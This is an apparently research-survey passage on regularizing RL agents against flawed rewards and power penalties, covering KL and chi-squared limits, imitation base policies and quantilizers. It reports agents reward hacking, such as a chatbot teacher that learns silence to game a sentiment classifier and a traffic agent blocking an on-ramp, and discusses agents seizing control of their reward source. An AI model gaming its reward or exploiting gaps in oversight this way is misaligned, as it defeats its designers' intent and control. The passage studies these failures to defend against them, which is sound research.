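Kwa and colleagues propose making the reward bounded or light-tailed. If no plan can score above a fixed maximum, a tiny chance of an extreme plan can't raise the average score much. The bound has to apply to each plan's score. They show that bounding the average instead makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its maximum, the agent does best by reducing its divergence from the base policy, and rare extreme plans let it keep a high average with almost no divergence.

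Fu and colleagues tested several ways of bounding learned rewards, and the results varied widely. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output stays between 0 and 1. After one pass through the training data, a model trained this way won about 71 percent of comparisons with the starting model on a standard benchmark, after correction for length. A model trained on the raw reward won 0.1 percent. A model trained with the reward clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average won none, perhaps because the limits move as the average rises. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced exploitation. Fu and colleagues attribute part of the sigmoid's success to more stable training, and its benefit was smaller with an algorithm that doesn't need to estimate future rewards. The results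 therefore don't cleanly test the theory about tails.

Bounding discards useful information when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. This is a reason to bound power penalties on one side only. A ceiling on R and a floor of zero on P̂ are enough to bound the proxy score from above. A ceiling on P̂ would not help bound the score from above, and it would make the most dangerous plans look no worse than moderately dangerous ones. A neural network can introduce such a ceiling by accident if it was never trained on large penalties and its output levels off.

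Bounding the scores also does not prevent ordinary exploitation. In the four-plan example, every score lies between −10 and 5, and the agent still picks C more than half the time at β = 0.25.

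## Should the limit apply to an agent's actions or to the states it reaches?

The agent in the four-plan example makes a single choice, but real agents may take thousands of steps. Designers then have to decide whether to keep the agent's action probabilities close to the base policy's in each state it visits, or to keep the two policies close in how often they reach each state. Action probabilities are easy to compare because both policies output them. How often the policies reach each state is harder to measure but more relevant to power.

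### How small differences add up

Suppose an agent's resources rise or fall by one unit at each step. The base policy chooses each direction half the time, and the agent chooses "up" 55 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.005 nats per step.

| Steps | Agent's average gain | Gain in base-policy standard deviations | Chance that the base policy gains as much | Total KL (nats) |
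|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.09% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 50 |

After 10,000 steps, the agent is usually in states that the base policy would almost never reach, although no single action looked unusual. Its power could grow even faster, since resources often help an agent get more resources.

Divergence adds up across steps, so a limit on the total would catch this drift, but a limit on the average per step would not. With discount factor γ, the divergence between the states and actions the two policies visit can be as large as the average action divergence divided by (1 − γ), which is 100 times the average at γ = 0.99. However, a limit on the total also restricts harmless changes. A limit of 5 nats over 10,000 steps allows an average of 0.0005 nats per step, and harmless changes such as rewording a message count toward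 it, as does gaining resources.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that this problem affects almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions. For each such penalty, the paper constructs an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but does worse than the base policy by the designers' measure. The environment has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one. At γ = 0.99, the base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1 percent per step, and the harmful policy does so with probability 2 percent. Their action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats, but the share of discounted time spent in the good state falls from a half to a third. Over longer horizons, with the probabilities scaled down to match, the action divergence shrinks toward zero while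 the harm stays about the same.

A simulator of diabetes patients gives a more realistic case. One policy's reward counted the cost of insulin, so the policy was slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

### The correlated-proxy theorem

The alternative is to limit the change in the occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

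μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E_π[Σₜ γᵗ·1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1. If rewards and penalties apply at each step, as in AUP, a policy's normalized return J(π, f) is the average of f over the policy's occupancy measure.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this to define a reasonable proxy. A proxy is r-correlated with the true objective if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true objective.

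Write f = R − λP for the true objective and f̂ = R − λP̂ for the proxy, with standard deviations σ_f and σ_f̂ under the base policy's occupancy measure. The theorem states that

[J(π, f) − J(π₀, f)]/σ_f ≥ (1/r)·{[J(π, f̂) − J(π₀, f̂)]/σ_f̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²(μ_π‖μ_π₀))}

for any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of μ_π/μ_π₀ over the agent's own visits, minus 1.

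To prove the theorem, we rescale both objectives to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true objective from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this bound to the difference and rearranging gives the theorem.

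Designers can't observe the left side, but they can maximize the right side, which amounts to maximizing

J(π, f̂) − κ·√χ²(μ_π‖μ_π₀), with κ = σ_f̂·√(1 − r²)

Laidlaw and colleagues call this coefficient λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. It falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

### Why χ² is stricter than KL about rare states

Suppose an agent visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy does. Each visit adds log 1,000, or about 7, to the average that defines KL divergence, but adds 1,000 to the average that defines χ². Raising the chance of an event from one in a million to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. Unlike a KL bound, a χ² bound therefore works for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance.

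In the four-plan example, where each plan counts as one state-action pair, the proxy and true objectives have a correlation of 0.75 under the base policy at λ = 2. The theorem sets κ at about 1.7. The agent that maximizes the χ² objective picks A 97 percent of the time and C 3 percent of the time. Its expected R − 2P is 3.36, compared with 1.13 for the base policy and 2.76 with the best KL penalty. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.89 over the base policy, and the actual improvement is 2.23.

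The χ² agent does better because it responds less sharply to high scores. It multiplies a plan's base probability by a factor proportional to the amount by which the score exceeds a cutoff, rather than a factor exponential in the score. Plans below the cutoff get probability zero. This eliminates D and gives C little advantage over A.

### What a penalty estimate has to satisfy

The theorem requires the estimate to be accurate only on the base policy's state-action pairs, which is helpful for learned penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the proxy's mean squared error on those pairs is at most ε times the true objective's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. A designer could therefore check an estimate of R − λP on a labeled sample of ordinary behavior. In the example, ε is 0.45, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.55.

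But a sample that happened to omit C would contain only correct estimates. The designer would then conclude that r = 1, set κ to zero and get the plain maximizer.

The correlation is also measured on the whole objective, so a high correlation doesn't imply a good penalty estimate. A model that estimated every penalty as zero would still give a correlation of 0.36 in the example, because reward alone is correlated with R − 2P. The theorem also compares the agent with the base policy on R − λP, so it allows the agent more power in exchange for enough extra reward. The χ² agent's expected true penalty is 1.3, about twice the base policy's.

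The Cauchy–Schwarz step also limits power separately. Applied to the true penalty P alone, it shows that the agent's expected penalty exceeds the base policy's by at most σ_P·√χ², where σ_P is the standard deviation of P under the base policy. This holds however bad the estimate P̂ is, but it offers little reassurance if P is already high or varies widely under the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where a better policy exists but the theorem's lower bound can never rise above zero. In those environments, an agent that maximized the bound would have no reason to leave the base policy.

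### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these limits in five environments, none with a power penalty. In four of them, people had specified the flawed reward by hand:

- In traffic control, it was average speed instead of commute time, and agents learned to block a highway on-ramp.
- In pandemic mitigation, it left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose monitoring, it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
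- In a gridworld about watering tomatoes, standing in a sprinkler made every tomato look watered.

The fifth environment was a chatbot trained on a learned reward from a 70-million-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward.

They compared KL and χ² limits on actions, on states alone and on state-action pairs, training five times with each coefficient. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

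| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Action KL | State-action KL | State-action χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 | not run |

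Limits on actions prevented the collapse but gave no clear improvement over the base policy in pandemic mitigation or glucose monitoring. In glucose monitoring, nearly all the benefit came from limiting occupancy (how often the agent visits each state) instead of actions, and using χ² divergence added little. In the gridworld, χ² made a bigger difference than the switch to occupancy.

In pandemic mitigation, limits on states alone did best, scoring −10.24 with KL. In traffic control, however, a χ² limit on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy and worse than a χ² limit on actions.

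These figures show what each method can achieve at its best coefficient, which a designer could not pick without the true reward. A method that works over a wide range of coefficients is therefore more useful. For the chatbot, χ² coefficients across a hundredfold range (0.0008 to 0.08) all beat the base policy, but only two of the nine KL coefficients clearly did. Even at the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs exploited the reward. In glucose monitoring, χ² and KL limits on state-action pairs each worked over about a fivefold range.

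### The divergence is an estimate too

No one can compute occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log(μ_π/μ_π₀). At each step, the method lowers the agent's reward in proportion to the estimated ratio, and the discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes.

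This brings back the original problem, because an agent can now favor states whose rarity the discriminator underestimates. Unlike a frozen penalty network, the discriminator learns from the states the agent visits, but this helps less with an agent that plans by searching, since it may choose a disastrous plan before the discriminator has trained on any similar states.

Laidlaw and colleagues introduce some of the error deliberately. They cap how much the discriminator can lower the reward in any one state, because training crashed without a cap, and they discard the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when estimating χ². Both steps can understate the divergence in the rarest states, the ones χ² is supposed to guard against. In their tests, making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little, and the discriminator's output in glucose monitoring closely matched the correct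 log ratio.

One of their results suggests that the approximation can still fail. In glucose monitoring, with the largest χ² coefficient they tried on state-action pairs, the agent scored −113.3, far below the base policy's −72.6. That coefficient equaled σ_f̂, which is large enough for any correlation, so an agent that improved the exact objective should have done at least as well as the base policy. The estimate must have been wrong, the training must have failed, or the experiment must have broken one of the theorem's conditions.

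Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reran the method in the same five environments and found that the discriminator was undertrained, so agents still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never reached, where the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. In pandemic mitigation and glucose monitoring, the discriminator flagged no such visits under any method, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them. They also prove a bound on the error of the estimated ratios. The part of the bound that depends on the data shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

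Their own method maximizes the agent's return under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a similar objective with a tighter bound. For the χ² agent in the four-plan example, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.89 to 1.01. In their experiments, the method had better worst-case returns than the original and remained competitive on true reward. Users can also choose r without the true reward by picking the value that gives the best worst-case return, though the paper acknowledges that no principled method exists for finding the best r.

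### When no coefficient separates exploitation from improvement

An occupancy limit can favor good policies over exploits only if the good ones are closer to the base policy or score better. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this in four gridworlds with hand-specified rewards. In each, it compares a safe base policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward, and checks whether any coefficient would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest regularized score.

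Often no coefficient worked. When the policies chose actions with probabilities that increased smoothly with estimated value, no coefficient worked in any of the 10 runs in three of the four gridworlds, though one worked in every run in the fourth. When the policies usually took the best action and occasionally a random one, a coefficient for the χ² version worked in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs across the four gridworlds.

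This is consistent with the theorem, since a strong enough limit still favors staying with the base policy. But it shows that safety may require giving up all of the possible improvement. The test is harsher than actual training, because Opryshko and colleagues compared only three fixed policies, and a regularized agent could settle on an intermediate one. The tomato gridworld was among their failures, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had their best result there. One likely reason is that Laidlaw and colleagues started from a policy trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random actions added, so it was already close to ideal.

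### Language-model agents

For chatbots, the choice between actions and states makes no difference. If a whole answer counts as one action, the action and occupancy divergences are identical. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if each token counts as an action, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. They expect the two measures to differ once developers train agents over many turns or with tools.

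Whether the two limits differ depends on what counts as a state. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replace the usual limit on actions with one on state-action occupancy, and define the state as the full transcript of actions and responses. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the ratio between the two policies, so the method needs no discriminator. But the same cancellation makes the occupancy KL equal to the discounted sum of the action KLs. Shi and colleagues wanted to stop small mistakes from compounding, and they describe their training objective as an approximation. They did not test whether the method prevents exploitation.

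A limit aimed at power would need a coarser description of the state, such as the agent's permissions, account balances and running programs. Two transcripts that left these unchanged would count as the same state, so the agent could word its messages freely. The theorem would still apply if reward and penalty depended only on this description, but the ratio would no longer simplify, so designers would probably need a discriminator again.

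Some recent training methods for such agents have no limit of either kind. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero, following other recent work. But *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) restores the KL penalty because training repeatedly on the same tasks narrows the agent's behavior.

Optimization can worsen exploitation in multi-step tasks too. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of safety gridworlds with hand-specified rewards. Training widened the gap between the reward the agents observed and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Larger models, different prompts and a bonus for varied behavior didn't fix this. There seems to be no published test of whether an occupancy limit would fix it, either for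 flawed rewards or for learned power penalties.

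## Can a learned imitation of a trusted agent serve as the base policy?

The guarantees for KL and χ² limits compare the agent with a base policy whose behavior the designers trust. But the agents they trust are usually people, such as careful engineers. Designers have records of what these people did, but don't know the probability that they would take each possible action. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that such records let designers evaluate KL(trusted‖agent), which averages over the trusted policy's actions. Designers can't calculate KL(agent‖trusted), because that requires the trusted policy's probability for whatever the agent does.

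Developers therefore train a model to predict the records and use it as the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can remove much of the protection, even if the model predicts very well and the people it imitates would never do anything dangerous.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Training a base policy π₀ to imitate a trusted policy τ makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, and regularizing the agent's policy π toward π₀ makes KL(π‖π₀) small, but together they put no limit on KL(π‖τ). Cohen and colleagues show this with an action that the trusted policy never takes. If the base policy and the agent both take it 1 percent of the time, KL(π‖π₀) is zero and KL(τ‖π₀) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because τ gives the action zero probability.

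This follows from the direction of the divergence. KL(τ‖π₀) averages over what people do, so it is large if the imitator rules out something they do, but barely increases if the imitator gives a small probability to something they don't.

In the four-plan example, suppose that people never pick C, the harmful plan with an estimated penalty of zero, and that its 1 percent base probability is the imitator's mistake. At β = 0.25, an agent regularized toward the people would almost always pick A, the useful plan, but an agent regularized toward the imitator picks C 60 percent of the time. To bring that below 1 percent, the imitator would have to give C a probability of about 1 in 15,000. An imitator that has seen people make this decision n times without picking C might reasonably give C a probability of about 1/n, so it would need about 15,000 demonstrations of this one decision, and it has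 none for a situation that nobody has faced before.

### Why a cautious imitator leaves room for an optimizer

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations and assumes that the base policy is Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian predictor. This predictor considers every computable model of the data, gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

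For any program that predicts people's behavior well, one can write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and afterwards predicts that people will act so as to nearly maximize a utility function U. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which cover descriptions of E, U and how close to the maximum the behavior must come, plus a fixed amount of code. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's. Because the two programs' predictions are identical until E happens, no amount of data from before E can change their relative weights.

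When E happens, the predictor still gives the maximizing behavior at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. An agent can then adopt that behavior with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ·log 2 nats. If Δ were 30 bits, the divergence would be at most 21 nats, no matter how long the agent kept this up or how unlike human behavior it was.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simplest events have already happened, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof requires only the arrival of a time step with a short description, such as a round number. The agent can also wait for such an event, because imitating the base policy in the meantime uses none of its KL budget.

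The theorem shows only that a policy with near-maximal utility exists close to the base policy. This result is worrying if such policies are dangerous, for instance because the surest way to earn maximal reward is to take control of whatever produces the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume this and cite earlier work in support.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the agent's objective, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself. A χ² limit would be much stricter than a KL limit, since a switch that had an actual KL divergence of 21 nats would have a χ² divergence of more than a billion. But it would still compare the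 agent with the imitator, not with the people it imitates.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar failure in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They set up a conversation in which the base version of Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent, with the same model as its base policy, wrote a teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply, so the experiment tests a learned reward rather than a learned penalty. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

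The experiments first used the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it kept the agent from learning at all. Later experiments therefore gave the agent a total KL budget for each episode and used a network designed to stay within it.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short turns let the agent collect more rewards before the episode ended, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or keep every reply empty, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move toward silence.

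Most of the divergence from the base policy came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. The policy in the theorem's proof follows the same pattern. It diverges once, when it switches to a simple behavior, and adds little divergence afterwards.

The agent's teaching got worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent.

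A budget of 10 nats can make any behavior certain if the base policy gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student making apologetic remarks in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict. This is a judgment, since nobody knows the true probability.

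### Total budgets and per-token averages

A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but this average is misleading because the agent uses its budget once and benefits for the rest of the episode. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the average matters by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. The 20-nat agent in long episodes also gave empty replies more often than the 10-nat agent in short ones, although both had the same average.

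Designers can also compare a total budget with the behavior they want to prevent. Suppose the base policy gives that behavior a probability of 1 in 22,000. An agent with a budget of 5 nats, half of what it would need to make the behavior certain, could still do it about 57 percent of the time if it used the whole budget for that purpose. Guaranteeing a probability below 1 percent would require a budget below 0.05 nats. The best KL penalty in the four-plan example used far more than that, so a budget this small would also rule out most of the improvement.

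### Opportunities to gain power

Cohen and colleagues did not study learned power penalties, so the following is inferred from their argument. People cannot copy themselves onto thousands of computers, and few have been given control of a whole company's systems, so an imitator trained on their behavior has little or no evidence about what they would do with such opportunities. Taking such an opportunity is simple to describe and useful for many goals, so a cautious predictor might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent could then take it every time, even if the people in the training data never would, and add 6.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator.

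The penalty model wasn't trained on such opportunities either, so a new kind of opportunity could weaken the KL penalty and the estimated power penalty at once. Designers who treated them as independent safeguards would then overestimate their combined strength.

How directly the theorem applies depends on how the penalty is imposed. If the agent observes a reward with the penalty already subtracted, its utility function is just the sum of what it observes, which takes very few bits to describe. If the penalty network is instead part of the utility function, Δ may have to include a description of the network, which could take millions of bits. The theorem would then guarantee almost nothing about what the agent can do while staying close to the base policy, though a simple power-seeking plan might still require only a small departure from it.

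### How far the argument reaches

Although no computer can run Solomonoff induction, Cohen and colleagues defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and conclude that a problem with it should make us wary of increasingly careful learning systems. Their experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows an optimizer amplifying a simple behavior, silence, that the base model hadn't ruled out. But silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. A cleaner test, which no one seems to have published, would train an imitator on the output of a known program and measure the agent's divergence from both the imitator and the program.

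Neural imitators can also fail in the opposite way, by being too confident in new situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied networks trained to predict both an expert's typical action and how much it varies. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted variation shrank toward zero when it should have grown. The KL penalty then pulled the agent strongly toward what may be a bad guess, which made training slow and unstable. Gaussian-process imitators, which stay uncertain where they lack data, fixed this. But the theorem implies that such uncertainty can leave an agent room to exploit a flawed objective. The experiments used robot-control tasks, and a language model's token probabilities may behave differently.

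Exact KL regularization leaves the relative odds of equally scored plans unchanged, so it preserves the imitator's mistakes among them. Actual training can make these mistakes less or more common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16 percent on average, ranging from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose by about 60 percentage points from its starting level.

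Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameters that all the problems share. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on every problem, and rejecting it makes it less likely. A penalty model that missed the same kind of power gain in every situation might do more damage than one with scattered errors, though nobody has tested this.

Finding the mistakes requires information from outside the training process. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, no one can identify them from even the complete training record. In their analysis, no correction based on that record alone, including regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Auditing some accepted answers for correctness can make such a correction possible. For a power penalty, the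 equivalent would be to measure the true penalty of some plans that the model estimates to be safe.

In a LessWrong discussion of the silent-teacher paper, a commenter compared its result to adversarial examples, images changed slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested comparing the agent with the base policy at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of whole conversations. A summary of the silent teacher's lesson would look odd even when each further empty reply looked normal. Like a limit on a coarse description of the agent's state, this would focus on the agent's overall behavior, but the designers would still need a good model of normal summaries.

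### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person, called the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

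Suppose two models remain plausible. One predicts A with probability 60 percent and D (doing nothing) with 40 percent. The other predicts A with 50 percent, D with 45 percent and C with 5 percent. The pessimistic imitator picks A with probability 50 percent and D with 40 percent, never picks C, and asks for help the other 10 percent of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and give C a positive probability.

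If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only increase KL(π‖π₀), so any agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. In particular, the agent never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable models. If the true model starts with prior weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, setting α = 10⁻⁸ makes this probability at least 99 percent. The guarantee holds only if the true model is one of the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. Designers also have to guess w to choose α.

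A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. This still permits endless requests. A probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. In a simulation where the imitator learned how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theorem's bound for that example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the candidate models start with equal weight, so it is little help in estimating how often a real system would ask. The theorem also applies only to the imitator acting alone, and an agent that optimizes could reach unfamiliar situations more often and have to ask more.

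Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal because nobody knows how to compute a faithful version of it for a modern language model. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) avoids Bayesian inference by assuming that an action the mentor called safe is probably also safe for similar inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds a guarantee of high reward. Both need a meaningful measure of similarity between inputs, which could be hard to define for new ways of gaining power.

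Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a computable relative of the pessimistic imitator. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which models those are. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned such a picture, and it abstained on 37 percent of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4.

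This algorithm might serve as a base policy for the same reason the pessimistic imitator might. An agent within b nats of the algorithm's output distribution would be within b + log R nats of the safe models' average, and log R is only 1.4 nats at R = 4. But the safe models are also imitations, and models trained on similar text may all assign too much probability to the same simple behavior. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models can overlap very little on long outputs, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain.

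## What does quantilization guarantee when the penalty estimate is wrong?

A quantilizer picks at random from the better plans that the base policy might choose, instead of taking the best plan it can find. This limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average over plans and so can let one rare plan become far more likely. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, using the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

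### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks every plan by its proxy score, R − λP̂, then goes down the list from the top, adding up the plans' base probabilities until the total reaches q. It gives each plan above this cutoff its base probability divided by q. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and plans below the cutoff get none. At q = 1, this is the base policy. As q approaches zero, the agent always takes the highest-scoring plan that the base policy could choose.

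Designers can do this without listing every plan. They can draw N plans from the base policy, score them and pick one at random from the best qN. For q = 0.1, the agent might draw 100 plans and choose randomly among the best ten. Best-of-n selection, which keeps only the top plan, is the case where q = 1/n.

### The bound and its proof

Let h be any measure of harm that is never negative, such as the true penalty P. Write Q for the quantilizer's probabilities. By construction, Q(x) is at most π₀(x)/q for every plan x, and so

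E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x)·h(x) ≤ Σ π₀(x)·h(x)/q = E_π₀[h]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

The proof doesn't assume that P̂ is accurate. P̂ affects only how the agent ranks plans, and the bound holds for every ranking, including one that puts the most harmful plans at the top. The bound also requires no assumption about the tails of the errors. If power is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean under the base policy, the quantilizer's expected power is still at most 1/q times that mean. A better penalty model still makes the agent more useful and usually safer.

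The bound holds even when the agent samples only a limited number of plans. Among N draws, a plan x appears Nπ₀(x) times on average, and the agent picks each copy with probability at most 1/(qN), so its overall probability of choosing x is at most π₀(x)/q. Drawing more plans brings the agent's average score closer to an exact quantilizer's but does not change the limit on harm.

### The four-plan example

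At λ = 2, the ranking is C, A, D, B. C is the harmful plan whose penalty the model estimates as zero, so it is always in the top fraction.

| q | Chance of A | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected reward | Expected true penalty | Bound on true penalty | Expected R − 2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 37% | 1% | 60% | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 2% | 24% | 4.54 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 2.66 |
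| 0.38 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 5.97 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 5.90 | 1.90 | 6.7 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 5.80 | 2.80 | 13.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 | 10 | 67 | −15 |

At q = 0.5, the agent earns almost twice the base policy's reward for a modest increase in harm. The best value of q is 0.38, the combined base probability of A and C, because the top fraction then excludes doing nothing and includes all of A, which minimizes C's share. At q = 0.01, C fills the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximizer.

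The bound is loose here partly because it allows for all the base policy's most harmful plans ranking at the top, whereas the model correctly ranks B at the bottom. Also, at q = 0.01, the bound is 67, which is higher than any plan's penalty.

### Why no other rule does better

A quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any policy that never raises a plan's probability to more than 1/q times its base probability. It gives the highest-scoring plan as much probability as this cap allows, then does the same for the second-highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Moving probability from any of these plans to a lower-scoring one could only reduce the expected score.

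The cap follows from requiring protection against every possible harm. Suppose designers know only that harm is never negative, and they want its expected value to be at most 1/q times its expected value under the base policy. If harm is 1 for one plan and 0 for all others, its expected value is that plan's probability. The harmful plan could be any plan, so each plan's probability must be at most 1/q times its probability under the base policy.

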